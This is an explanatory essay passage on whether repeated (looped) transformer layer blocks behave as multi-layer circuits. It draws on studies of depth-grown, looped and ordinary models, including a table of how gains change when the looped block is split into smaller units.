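Ordinary training never runs a block twice in a single pass, so there is no particular reason for a model's blocks to be repeatable, but some other training methods provide one. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of model. The first was an ordinary 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. The second was "depth-grown", which means that training began with fewer layers and repeatedly inserted copies of middle layers, which could then develop separately. The third was looped, with the same layers running several times in each pass throughout training.

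Repeating a block of four middle layers made depth-grown models up to twice as accurate at copying a list of words, although they had never run a block twice before. The first extra pass improved accuracy the most, a second usually brought it to its highest, and further passes often lowered it. The ordinary model rarely improved. Kapl and colleagues searched only blocks of four layers, and both methods of growing produced the same pattern, so this gain is less likely to come from picking the best of many results than gains found by searching hundreds of blocks.

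The depth-grown and looped models also shared a pattern that repeated every four layers. In each group of four, one layer depended directly on most of the layers before it, as if it collected their results. This is good evidence that several layers function as a unit in these models, but the unit is as long as the block that the researchers copied or looped during training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces similar units.

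Swapping single layers in the middle did much more damage to a model that looped all its layers than to the ordinary or depth-grown models. A looped model with separate first and last layers was about as robust as those models. A model with a strongly repetitive structure can therefore still depend closely on the order of its layers, as a multi-step circuit would.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a block must stay together. Its main model, Von, has 28 layers and 395 million parameters and chooses among given answers. Berghaus and colleagues trained Von to run layers 9 to 17 up to four times with the damped update. Some test questions described the positions of objects in 6 to 10 statements, more than any story in training, and asked how two of the objects were related. On these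 questions, Von reached 85.7 percent accuracy with four passes, compared with 70.6 percent for a model trained without the loop. Berghaus and colleagues looped roughly the middle third of the layers in every model and did not search for the range that worked best.

They then trained variants that divided the nine layers into smaller units and ran each unit four times before moving on to the next. All the variants used the same amount of compute per question. The table shows the gain over a single pass on longer problems, measured on development data.

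| What repeats as a unit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Layers 9 to 17 together | 8.7 |
| Groups of 4 and 5 layers | 7.9 |
| Three groups of 3 | 5.9 |
| Four groups of 2, and 1 single layer | 4.0 |
| Each of the 9 layers separately | 1.5 |
| Each of all 28 layers separately (two passes) | 1.5 |

This counts against the simplest kind of refinement, in which each layer could do its work just as well alone. Suppose layer 10 finds a statement about the current object, and layer 11 moves on to the other object in that statement. Running them in the order 10, 11, 10, 11 follows two links in a chain of such statements, while 10, 10, 11, 11 follows only one, because layer 10 finds the same statement twice. Berghaus and colleagues explain the difference by saying that repeating the whole block feeds the later layers' results back into the earlier ones.

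The results don't fit Ng's explanation well either. The gain shrank gradually with more cuts, and the difference between one block of nine layers and two blocks of four and five was within the margin of error. If layers 9 to 17 formed a circuit that worked only as a whole, cutting it in two should have removed most of the gain. The results look more like the effect of many short chains of different lengths, with each cut interrupting some of them.

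Berghaus and colleagues also let the loop update only certain words in the story. Updating the statements that belong to the chain worked about as well as updating all of them, while updating irrelevant statements barely helped. Random disturbances between passes mostly persisted to the end, and large ones grew, so the loop does not settle on a stable answer the way a refinement process might.

These findings apply to a model trained to loop. When Berghaus and colleagues looped the ordinarily trained version of Von only at test time, its accuracy went from 70.6 to 70.7 percent on the longer problems and fell on the other two groups of questions. The multi-layer structure may have developed because the training rewarded it. The evidence that blocks of layers act as units remains much weaker in models not trained to loop.

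In those models, circuits of different lengths also overlap. Suppose one circuit uses layers 10 to 12, a second uses layers 11 to 15 and a third uses layers 8 to 11. Repeating layers 10 to 12 runs the whole first circuit twice, but it also reruns the beginning of the second and the end of the third. Tasks that depend on the first circuit may improve while tasks that depend on the other two get worse. No choice of block avoids this, since extending it to layer 15 to cover the second circuit would add parts of others. The best block for a benchmark is therefore the one with the best balance of gains and losses on the benchmark's questions, and the block's boundaries need not match those of any circuit.
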